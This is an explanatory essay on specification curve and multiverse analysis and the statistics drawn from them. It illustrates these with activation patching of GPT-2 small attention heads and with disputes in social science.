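# Drawing statistical conclusions from many analysis specifications, with application to neural network interpretability

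## What is a specification curve, and what is there to infer from it?

A specification curve plots the estimates that many reasonable analyses give for a single question, one per analysis, sorted from smallest to largest. A panel underneath marks the decisions behind each estimate. Each decision, such as how to treat outliers, is a *choice*, and each way of making it is an *option*. A *specification* is a way of running the analysis with every choice fixed. *Multiverse analysis* is the practice of running and reporting all the defensible specifications instead of one.

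Specification curve analysis was developed in psychology and economics, where two competent researchers can reach different findings from the same data because only one of them dropped an outlier. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, has the same problem, and researchers there have started to borrow the method. It is less clear that the accompanying statistics still apply, because the tests and averages people compute from specification curves rest on assumptions about how the data were generated, and experiments on neural networks generate data differently.

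### One attention head, one sentence

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification and looked for the parts of the model that perform it. They concentrated on the attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of twelve layers. From here on, the running example is whether a given head helps the model to answer "Mary".

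Before it outputs a word, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. We can measure "help" using the *logit difference*, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". At zero the two names are equally probable, and each unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1. One advantage of this measure, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains, is that a component that boosts both names equally does not change it.

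To find out what a head contributes, researchers interfere with it. *Patching* replaces the head's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the activation from a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the original, "clean" sentence and store the output of every head.
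2. Run a "corrupted" sentence, for instance one in which "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored value from the clean run.

If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the head was carrying something relevant. Zhang and Nanda express the size of the swing as a fraction:

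effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. With made-up numbers, suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1. The effect is then 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so this one head restores a fifth of what the corruption destroyed.

The same operation also works in the other direction, by putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a toy case. If the correct answer requires both head A and head B, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but breaking either one ruins it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one doesn't change it.

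*Ablation* instead replaces the activation with a neutral value, either zero or an average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues used averages, partly because zero is an arbitrary value for a head to output and gave noisy results.

They ended up with a *circuit* of 26 heads, where a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Three of these heads, which they called name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. When they knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. So a head can contribute to the behaviour in the intact model even when knocking it out has hardly any effect.

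Wang's team assembled its circuit by hand. *Circuit discovery* now usually means running an algorithm that scores every connection in the network by its effect on the output and keeps those with high scores.

### How a few choices become a grid

None of this settles how to run the experiment. Someone testing a single head has to decide at least the following:

- what to put in place of the head's output: zero, an average, or the activation from another sentence;
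- how to corrupt the sentence: change the second "John", change "Mary" and the first "John" to the names of strangers, or add random noise to the model's numerical representation of a name;
- which metric to use: the logit difference, the probability of "Mary", or the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's whole distribution over next words has moved;
- where to put the threshold above which an effect counts;
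- which sentences to run, and how many;
- which *seed* to use, the seed being the number that fixes a random step, such as the sampling of sentences from templates.

Changing the metric does more than change the units of an effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

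Researchers have made these choices differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks the ablation method alone into six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to intervene on components, connections or whole paths, what value to insert, at which word positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier papers it compares used the same combination.

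Zhang and Nanda's experiments contain a small grid that shows what follows for the running example. They corrupted the sentence in two places and by two methods and applied three metrics, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. For the name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 the verdicts came out like this:

| Words corrupted | Method | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
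|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "John" | other name | 9.9 only | 9.9 only | 9.9 only |
| second "John" | noise | 9.9 only | neither | neither |
| "Mary" and first "John" | other names | both | 9.9 only | both |
| "Mary" and first "John" | noise | both | both | both |

Head 9.9 passes in ten of the twelve specifications and head 9.6 in five. Someone who ran only one specification could have reported a clear yes or no about head 9.6, and the write-up would not have shown that other specifications disagree. Head 9.6 never passes when the corruption affects only the second "John", but it passes in five of six specifications when the corruption affects the other two names. Zhang and Nanda suggest that corrupting different words makes patching trace different information through the model. If so, the upper and lower halves of the table measure slightly different things.

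A grid of twelve specifications is small. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) built a much larger one for circuit discovery on the same task and model. It included seven ways to ablate. Five of them use a corrupted sentence, which came in four kinds, and the other two don't use one, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 distinct combinations of ablation and corruption. Multiplying by six objectives for the discovery algorithm, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt styles and five seeds for sampling prompts gives 15,840 specifications. The resulting circuits differed widely.

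### Units and specifications

Each of the twelve verdicts in the table is based on an average over 500 sentences. Those sentences are the *units*, the things a researcher samples or randomises. In a psychology experiment the units are usually people. The number of units and the number of specifications can change independently. For example, adding a fourth metric to Zhang and Nanda's grid would increase the specifications from twelve to sixteen but leave the number of sentences at 500.

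Much of the theory depends on distinguishing units from specifications, which are easy to confuse because both come in large numbers and end up as rows in a spreadsheet. The distinction matters because units often have two properties that specifications generally lack.

The first is *independence*. Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. If a program draws the names and the template for each sentence separately, then knowing a head's effect on sentence 17 doesn't help us predict its effect on sentence 203, once we know the distribution they both come from. But two specifications run on the same sentences share a sample, so their results are not independent. If the sample happens to contain many sentences on which head 9.6 matters a lot, the logit difference and the probability will probably both be high.

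The second condition, *exchangeability*, is weaker. Items are exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Sentences drawn at random are exchangeable because swapping the numbers of sentences 17 and 203 doesn't change any probabilities. Exchangeable items need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, but an ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely. In most cases, specifications are not even exchangeable. "Noise" and "other name" describe different operations, so we have no reason to expect the same distribution of results after swapping their labels.

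Units get these properties from random sampling or random assignment, but specifications come from a list that somebody wrote down. Mahale calls the 15,840 specifications a designed grid, not an independent sample, and so computes no p-value across them.

The *estimand* is the quantity in the world, or in the model, that an analysis is meant to estimate. For circuit discovery Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it as

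μ = E[S(x, x′)]

Here S is the effect of one component on one pair of sentences, the clean x and the corrupted x′, and E is the average over every pair that could have come up. An experiment with 500 pairs gives an estimate of μ, and a different 500 would give a slightly different estimate. This matters for multiverse analysis because x′ is part of the definition of μ, so changing the method of corruption may change μ itself as well as the estimate.

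### From Leamer to the multiverse

Researchers worried about unreported alternative analyses long before interpretability existed as a field. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) wrote that econometricians like to present themselves as agricultural experimenters, who divide a farm into plots, assign fertiliser at random and compare the yields. He called this flattering picture "grossly misleading". Extreme bounds analysis, the remedy associated with him, runs a regression with every possible combination of control variables and accepts a relationship as robust only if it is statistically significant in all of them. This standard is harsh because one poor regression among thousands can disqualify a finding. In *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions*, Xavier Sala-i-Martin (1997) proposed a softer standard, which takes a weighted average of the test statistics across the regressions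 and tests whether that average is significant.

A later review, *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, describes the effect of sensitivity analysis on economists' practice as healthy but not revolutionary. It attributes progress mainly to better research designs, meaning real and natural experiments.

The word "multiverse" came from psychology. In 2016 Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel re-examined a study on whether women's fertility and relationship status together affect their political attitudes. They took alternative ways of coding the data from the original team's earlier publications and ran between 120 and 210 specifications. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman later described the exercise, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, as mainly a tool for criticism, a way of showing how easily the result could have come out differently. The 2016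 paper predicted that typical multiverses would be smaller than its own, but some have since included billions of models.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the specification curve in *Specification Curve* (2015; journal version 2020). They included only "reasonable" specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are likely to be statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. Their main example was a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Five choices, such as which storms to exclude and which regression to fit, produced 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to twelve deaths more for a feminine name. Nearly all were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

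Simonsohn and colleagues also added a *joint test*, which earlier approaches had lacked. This is a single test of a null hypothesis about all the specifications together. They acknowledged that the specifications are not independent, but their test requires only that the hurricanes be exchangeable, in the sense that any storm could have received any name.

### Four things to infer

Researchers can use a grid of results to answer several questions, and they do not always say which one they are asking. Head 9.6, with five detections out of twelve, is a useful example for distinguishing these questions.

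The joint test tests whether there is any effect at all. Its null hypothesis is that head 9.6 contributes nothing under any specification. The twelve specifications share a model and overlap in their methods, so we can't calculate how surprising five successes would be under this hypothesis by treating the specifications as independent trials.

A second aim is to find out which specifications show the effect. Testing twelve specifications gives twelve chances for a false positive, so anyone who singles out a particular row of the table must first correct for multiple testing.

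The analyst may instead want to know how much each choice affects the result. For head 9.6, the choice of which words to corrupt clearly makes a large difference, and the choice of metric makes a smaller one. With thousands of specifications, nobody can see these effects by eye, so the analyst has to divide the variance among the choices and their interactions.

Finally, one may want to combine the estimates of how much the head contributes from all the specifications into a single best one. This is the most demanding goal, because an average is meaningful only if the numbers in it measure the same quantity. In Zhang and Nanda's grid, four of the twelve effects are fractions of the lost logit difference, four are changes in probability and four are changes in KL divergence, so they do not even share a scale.

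## What do the curve and its summary numbers say on their own?

An analyst can inspect the curve before running any tests. It has two panels that share a horizontal axis, and each position on that axis is one specification. The upper panel shows the estimates in sorted order, often with a confidence interval around each. The lower panel has a row for each option, grouped by choice, with a dot wherever a specification uses that option. The dots directly below an estimate therefore show all the options that produced it.

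All the estimates on a curve need the same units, so Zhang and Nanda's three metrics would require three curves, each with four specifications.

*A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to read such a plot. A reader can pick an option and look up to see where its estimates fall, or pick a stretch of the curve and look down to see which options produced it. On the hurricane curve, every estimate below zero comes from a specification that leaves out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey. Leaving them out does not always make the estimate negative, since the original study also did so and got a positive one. Combinations of options are harder to spot, because the specifications that share a particular pair are usually scattered along the axis. Some researchers sort the columns by option instead, which groups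 specifications with the same combination but breaks up the curve.

The shape of the upper panel can mislead because sorted numbers always rise from left to right. A smooth climb from negative to positive would appear even if every specification measured zero plus noise. The useful information is in how high the curve lies and how far it climbs.

### When there are too many specifications to plot

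The hurricane study has 1,728 specifications, too many to plot as legible columns on one page. *Specification Curve Analysis* plotted the 100 most extreme and a random 200 of the rest. Extreme results therefore fill a third of the columns, although they make up only about 6% of the specifications.

The supplement to the article offers three alternatives, one of which replaces the dots with smoothed lines. For each option, the analyst gives every specification a 1 if it uses the option and a 0 if it doesn't, then takes a moving average along the ranking. The height of the line is roughly the percentage of specifications with similar estimates that use the option. An option unrelated to the size of the estimate would give a flat line. For example, about half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not control for the year of the storm, compared with about a fifth of those near the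 median. The share rises again among the highest estimates, so leaving out the year is more common at both extremes.

Another version stacks the lines for each choice, since they always add up to 100%. The last version keeps a dot for every specification but shifts each dot up or down at random so that they don't cover one another. Smoothing makes the general pattern easier to see but no longer shows the individual specifications.

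### What the usual summaries leave out

Most write-ups also reduce the curve to a few numbers: the median or mean, the range, the share of estimates with the predicted sign and the share that are statistically significant. Suppose ten specifications give these made-up effects for two attention heads, A and B:

| Head | Ten effects, sorted |
|---|---|
| A | −0.02, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.40 |
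| B | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.20, 0.20, 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 |

Heads A and B both have a median effect of 0.20, a range of 0.42 and nine positive effects out of ten. But eight of A's effects are close to 0.20, while most of B's are near either zero or 0.4. The median describes B poorly, and knowing which analysis choice separates the two groups would be more useful.

The range depends only on the lowest and highest estimates, so adding specifications can widen it but never narrow it. The hurricane estimates go as high as twelve extra deaths, but Hall and colleagues report a mean of only 1.63, so most of the estimates must lie in the lower half of the range.

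The share of estimates with the predicted sign gives an effect of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.40. It also tends towards 0% or 100%, because estimates from the same sample often have the same sign.

The share of specifications that give a significant result depends on both the size of the effect and the precision of the estimates. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reran three published studies in computational social science under many specifications. One study had reported that schoolchildren tend to spend time with classmates who are about as helpful as they are. Of 324 specifications, 47 supported this finding with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Depending on the specification, between 3 and 12 classrooms had usable data, and the intervals were wider with fewer classrooms. Some specifications may therefore have missed significance only because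 they had less data.

Interpretability researchers can often choose how much data to use. Going from 500 template sentences to 50,000 makes the standard errors ten times smaller, and with enough data almost any specification whose true effect isn't exactly zero will become significant. A high share of significant results may therefore reflect the computing budget more than the importance of the head.

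None of these summaries shows which options produced which results, as Hall and colleagues also point out. In the classroom study, 47 of the 324 results (15%) were supportive. That included 41 of the 162 results (25%) when the analysts measured similarity by the absolute difference between two children's scores, but only 6 of the 162 (4%) when they squared the difference.

### When the claim is a category

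Many claims are about categories rather than numbers, such as whether head 9.6 is part of the circuit, or whether a circuit is small, medium or large. These claims have no numerical median, but we can still measure how much the specifications agree.

The *modal share* is the share of specifications that support the most common claim. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different specifications drawn at random support different claims. If n_c of the N specifications support claim c, the flip rate is

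F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the claims. There are N(N − 1) ways to draw one specification and then another, and in n_c(n_c − 1) of them both support claim c. The sum therefore gives the probability of agreement, and F is what remains.

Suppose ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 among three claims. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree, so the flip rate is F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The modal share also happens to be 0.6. A split of 6 and 4 has the same modal share but a flip rate of 0.53. If the four dissenting specifications all supported different claims, the flip rate would be 0.67.

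F is highest when the specifications spread evenly over the k possible claims. It then equals (1 − 1/k) × N/(N − 1), which for a large grid is practically 1 − 1/k. The ceiling is thus about 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim and 0.9 for a claim with ten possible values, so a flip rate of 0.5 is as bad as possible in the first case and moderate in the second. If N is not a multiple of k, the ceiling is slightly lower than the formula gives. Here are the results for the made-up split and for Zhang and Nanda's twelve specifications:

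| Question | Split | Modal share | F | Ceiling of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example, three claims | 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Is head 9.9 detected? | 10, 2 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Is head 9.6 detected? | 7, 5 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Which of the two heads are detected? | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

For head 9.6, the specifications disagree almost as much as possible. The last row combines the two yes-or-no questions into one with four possible answers, and its flip rate is higher than the flip rate of either question alone. In general, splitting a category never lowers F, and merging categories never raises it. An analyst could therefore make results look more or less stable by redefining the categories. Mahale, who applies the flip rate to circuits, guards against this by recomputing it under several ways of grouping circuits by size.

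Mahale also attaches an uncertainty interval to F by bootstrapping, redrawing the list of specifications with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating F each time. It's important to redraw specifications rather than pairs because a single odd specification affects every pair it belongs to, which is nine of the 45 pairs when there are ten specifications. Once an analyst has run the whole grid, its flip rate is known exactly, so the interval can only describe how F might vary if the grid had contained a different mix of similar specifications.

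### Is a common result more likely to be right?

F is a probability, but its only random step is a draw from the analyst's own list of specifications. Seven of the twelve specifications fail to detect head 9.6, so a random draw has a 58% chance of picking one that fails. That figure is not the probability that the head doesn't matter, because the curve is not a probability distribution over the truth.

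Hall and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability". The conclusion would follow only if every specification were equally likely to be correct. But the specifications are neither a random sample nor independent of one another, and readers may not agree that all of them are valid. Histograms and density plots probably make the illusion stronger, because people are used to reading them as probabilities.

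Another study that Linde and colleagues reran shows how arbitrary the frequencies can be. It used machine learning to detect personality traits in German politicians' public statements, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties signal more "communion" (roughly, warmth towards others). Linde and colleagues tried 960 combinations of classifier, training data, sentence sample and final regression. Most of the estimates had the same sign as the original.

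Of the 960 combinations, 384 use support vector machines (an older type of classifier), 288 use fine-tuned transformer models, and 288 use prompted large language models. Support vector machines are the largest group because they have four settings with two options each, including whether to reduce words to their stems. If Linde and colleagues had not varied stemming, the share of support vector machines would have dropped from 40% to 25%, which could have changed the mix of results without adding any information about politicians.

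The percentage of specifications that agree with the original study also depends on whether one counts the runs that failed completely or in part. Several language models gave no usable label for many of the sentences, and one of them, Teuken, failed on more than half. Failures were more common for some parties than for others.

Hall and colleagues recommend a *possibilistic* reading instead. Any result from a justified specification counts as possible, and how often it appears has no bearing on whether it is correct. Near-duplicate specifications then do no harm, because repeating a result doesn't make it more possible.

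This reading has a drawback, because a single specification is enough to make a result possible. For the hurricanes, a few negative estimates leave even the direction of the effect open. Adding specifications can make more results possible but can never rule any out, so more thorough analysts end up with vaguer conclusions. Leamer's extreme bounds analysis has the same drawback. Rohrer and colleagues note that the possibilistic reading makes sense only if every specification on the list is justified. Even then, they call it "typically unattractive" and find it hard to blame readers who slip back into thinking in probabilities.

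Under either reading, drawing a conclusion from a list of specifications still requires judgement about which of them to trust. Weights could express that judgement, but Hall and colleagues knew of no published multiverse that had used them. The frequencies are still useful for describing the grid, and F and the modal share provide only that description.

### Probability boxes

*Milliways* (Sarma, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) treats the uncertainty within each specification as probabilistic and the differences between specifications as possibilistic.

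For a single specification, their software draws a *consonance curve*, which gives the p-value from testing each possible effect size against the data. The curve peaks at the estimate and falls on both sides. A horizontal cut at a height of 0.05 marks the ends of the 95% confidence interval. To combine several specifications, the software keeps the highest and lowest p-values at each effect size. The band between them is a *probability box*, or p-box. A horizontal cut through the box gives a range for each end of the confidence interval.

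Suppose three specifications give these 95% intervals for a head's effect: −0.03 to 0.15, 0.02 to 0.18, and 0.05 to 0.25. The combined interval's lower end lies between −0.03 and 0.05, and its upper end lies between 0.15 and 0.25. Only the first interval contains zero, so the combined interval "possibly" overlaps zero. It would "definitely" overlap zero if all three intervals contained zero, and definitely not if none did.

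Adding ten more copies of the second specification would not change the box, but one bad specification can still enlarge it, so someone has to vet the list. Sarma and colleagues let readers remove options they consider unjustified and see how the box changes. They tested the software with five researchers, one of whom could not complete the tasks. Another called the results "definitely inconclusive", but said that slightly more of them seemed to suggest a positive effect. This comment suggests that the probabilistic reading is hard to give up.

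### A map of specifications

A p-box keeps the outer limits of the results and discards their arrangement in between. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, propose a way to keep it. They represent each specification by a probability distribution for the effect, for example a normal distribution centred on the estimate m with the standard error s as its standard deviation. They then define a distance d between two specifications. For normal distributions, one natural measure, the Wasserstein distance, is

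d² = (m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a map with the estimate on one axis and the standard error on the other. Two specifications with the same estimate but different standard errors look the same in a list of estimates but are at different points on the map.

The *diameter* is the largest distance between any two specifications. The *barycentre* is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the specifications, and the *dispersion* is that minimum average.

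Saraceno and Calcagnì tried this on the hurricane data with 256 specifications, which differed in how they transformed four control variables. The barycentre has a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.089. In their regression, 0.149 corresponds to about 16% more deaths for each extra unit of femininity in a storm's name. The diameter is 0.118. The two specifications furthest apart have estimates of 0.088 and 0.205, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the diameter. The points form several separate groups, and which specifications have the highest estimates depends largely on how they transform wind speed and storm damage.

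Saraceno and Calcagnì do not interpret the frequencies of specifications as probabilities, but their barycentre still gives every specification equal weight. Adding more specifications of one kind therefore moves it towards them, as it would an ordinary mean. The diameter doesn't have this problem, but it depends entirely on the two most distant specifications.

The distances are also hard to interpret unless all the specifications estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise two points may lie far apart because they estimate different quantities. Linde and colleagues drew two curves instead of one because half of their 960 combinations used a linear regression on party averages and the other half used a logistic mixed-effects model, which has a different estimand.

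## Do all the specifications measure the same thing?

The median of a specification curve estimates something only if the specifications share an estimand. To see why, split the estimate from specification s into three parts:

estimate_s = μ_s + bias_s + error_s

Here μ_s is the estimand, bias_s is how far the method would miss it even with unlimited data, and error_s is the error due to the particular sample. If every specification has the same μ and the biases are small, the median is a reasonable estimate of μ. If the μs differ, the median depends on how many specifications the analyst included for each estimand. Suppose six specifications measure an effect of 0 and four measure another effect of 0.4. If every estimate is perfect, the median is 0. Adding three more specifications for the second effect moves the median to 0.4.

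### Three ways in which options differ

Researchers who build multiverses usually call their options arbitrary or equally reasonable. In *A Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) complain that researchers rarely explain why, and describe three ways options can fail to be equivalent.

*Measurement nonequivalence* means that some options measure the same thing better than others. They can differ in reliability, for example, which is the share of the variation in a score that is signal rather than noise. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that the reliability of a 25-item questionnaire drops from 0.80 to 0.39 if a researcher uses only four of its items, and to 0.14 with a single item. Noisier scores usually make an association look weaker.

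Interpretability has a similar case in the "backup" heads that take over when the name mover heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of ranking GPT-2 small's heads to find these backups, scoring each ranking from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A ranking based on ablating one head at a time scores between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for which other heads are already ablated scores between 0.94 and 0.97. Giving both rankings equal weight in a grid would dilute a good measure with a poor one.

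*Effect nonequivalence* means that the options target different effects. Suppose inflammation causes depression partly by causing pain. A regression that controls for pain estimates the direct effect of inflammation, and one that leaves pain out estimates the total effect. The two estimates can differ even when both are correct. The two directions of patching also target different effects, which is why they can give different results for the same head.

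*Power or precision nonequivalence* means that the options estimate the same effect with different amounts of noise. In a study of social class and generosity that Del Giudice and Gangestad cite, different exclusion rules left samples of 114 to 300 people. An interpretability researcher creates the same problem by running some specifications on 50 sentences and others on 5,000.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then sort the choices themselves into three types:

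- **Type E (equivalence).** There are good reasons to expect practically the same answer from every option. An example is the seed for sampling sentences from a fixed set of templates.
- **Type N (nonequivalence).** Some options are better justified for the question at hand. If a claimed circuit is a set of connections, for instance, Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should test it by ablating connections and not whole heads.
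- **Type U (uncertainty).** Nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. Before anyone had checked, the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary") was a choice like this. Miller and colleagues later found that the published circuit for indirect object identification reproduces the model's behaviour consistently better when "John" comes first.

Only Type E choices belong in a single multiverse. For a Type N choice, the analyst drops the worse options, or analyses them separately if they answer another question of interest. Type U choices belong in separate analyses that are reported as exploratory.

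### How a large grid can hide an effect

To show what happens when specifications don't all measure the same thing, Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Four biomarkers measured inflammation, one of them badly. They first ran all 1,216 combinations of 19 ways of using the biomarkers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and these included both positive and negative effects.

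Then they went through the choices one at a time, which left twelve specifications. Six controlled for fatigue and six did not, because it was unclear which was right. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the estimate. If fatigue is a step between inflammation and depression, an analyst who wants the direct effect has to control for it. The two causal models fit the data equally well. Without the control for fatigue, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect. With it, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01 and none was significant.

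The full grid failed because each choice that includes an unjustified option shrinks the share of sound specifications. With five choices of two options each, one of them unjustified, only 1 in 32 specifications (3%) is entirely sound. With three options each, two of them unjustified, only 1 in 243 is.

Del Giudice and Gangestad knew the true causal model in this example because they designed it. Rohrer and colleagues expect Type U choices to be common in real research, because social scientists are often unsure of the causal model. They also worry that researchers will classify options as equivalent when this suits their conclusions, and that everyone will end up with their own multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must publish their reasons for each classification, which makes the classification easier to criticise but won't make people agree.

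### Teenagers, screens and potatoes

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran specification curve analyses on three large surveys and found that more use went with slightly lower well-being, with median standardised coefficients between −0.01 and −0.04. They noted that regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and concluded that the link with technology was too small to matter in practice.

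"Technology use" in these analyses included television and social media, and "well-being" included ratings by teenagers and by their parents. Del Giudice and Gangestad add that more than 15,000 of the well-being measures were single items or shortened combinations of questionnaire items, and that many of these were unreliable.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022), in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor Mental Health*, reproduced the original numbers. They then analyzed each digital activity separately, separated girls from boys, stopped controlling for variables that might lie on the causal path, and gave every well-being scale equal weight. With these changes, the median coefficients for girls and social media were between −0.11 and −0.24, a stronger association than the one between mental health and binge drinking or hard drugs.

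Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, looked for associations that cancel out, using two of the surveys and a Bayesian method of choosing control variables. In the American survey, teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with those who didn't use them. Moderate television viewing, however, was associated with lower odds than light viewing. In the British survey, the heaviest users of social media had 2.72 times the odds of self-reported depressive symptoms, compared with non-users. When parents did the rating, the heaviest users had about half (0.49) the odds of serious difficulties that non-users had. Averaging the teenagers' and parents' results gives an association near zero, which matches neither set of answers.

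None of this shows that social media causes harm. Semken and Rossell point out that sadness may lead teenagers to use more technology. Twenge and colleagues chose their changes after the original results were public, and anyone who splits a dataset into enough activities and subgroups will find some larger associations. But the original median doesn't show whether girls who use a lot of social media feel worse, because most of the specifications behind it measured something else.

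### Billions of regressions

A newer dispute is about how much of the disagreement between specifications counts as uncertainty. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, ran nearly 400 million regressions on what makes welfare states more generous. They combined 262,143 sets of control variables with six measures of generosity, seven groups of countries, three periods and several statistical settings. Most of the 18 possible causes were significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. Across this and three other topics, the choice of outcome measure and sample affected the results more than the choice of control variables.

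The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected in a published letter that combining options mechanically and then selecting models by how well they fit greatly overstates the uncertainty, according to a summary from her own group (Quantitative Social Research, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). Rohrer and colleagues report that once she fixed a target estimand in her reanalysis, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability.

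In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answer that nobody agrees on which specifications are justified. For example, researchers may disagree about whether to test a theory about unions on all OECD countries, on the EU or only on Western Europe. They also note that even in Auspurg's restricted set of specifications, over 65% of the coefficients linking union membership to social spending were statistically insignificant.

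That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also depends on how precise the estimates are. The question about countries also supports Auspurg's argument, since the effect of unions in the EU and their effect across the OECD are different quantities that need not be equal. The outcome measure and the sample, which Ganslmeier and Vlandas found to matter most, are the choices most likely to change the estimand. But they are right that theory doesn't always determine which estimand to choose. For example, political scientists have several competing indices of democracy and no agreed way to pick one.

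### When mixed estimands are useful

Mixing estimands is less of a problem when the aim is to criticise a literature. Rohrer and colleagues note that research questions are often vague, so researchers may switch between estimands without noticing. The estimand then becomes one more thing they can adjust until a result appears. A multiverse that includes all the estimands they might plausibly have tried shows how much freedom they had. The spread of its results describes the literature rather than uncertainty about a single effect.

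Interpretability is open to this criticism. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the method had shown. A typical example is calling a set of components "the circuit" for a behaviour when the experiment measured only how one kind of ablation affects the output.

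### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Different ablations measure different effects. If h is a head's output, the effect of replacing it with some value a is

effect(a) = E[LD(x)] − E[LD(x; h = a)]

where the second term is the average logit difference after the replacement. Zero ablation sets a = 0, mean ablation sets it to the average of h over the reference sentences, and resample ablation, another name for patching from a corrupted sentence, sets it to h(x′). Changing a therefore changes the estimand.

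Miller and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made this point prominent, explain that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the reference sentences, whereas zero ablation removes everything. Every sentence in the running example calls for a name, so a signal for "a name comes next" is the same in all of them. Zero ablation would destroy this signal and mean ablation would keep it. The right choice depends on whether the task includes working out that a name is needed.

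Mean and resample ablation also differ from each other. For example, a head might output 0 for half the sentences and 2 for the other half, and a later component might respond only to values above 1. Mean ablation sets the head's output to 1, which never triggers the later component, while resample ablation triggers it half the time.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem on tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights, so they knew exactly what each network computed. One network computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves that information intact while zero ablation destroys it. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-discovery algorithms that use resample ablation, but their answer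 key was based on zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to fail. With a key that matched the ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly, so the apparent failure came from the mismatched key rather than from noise.

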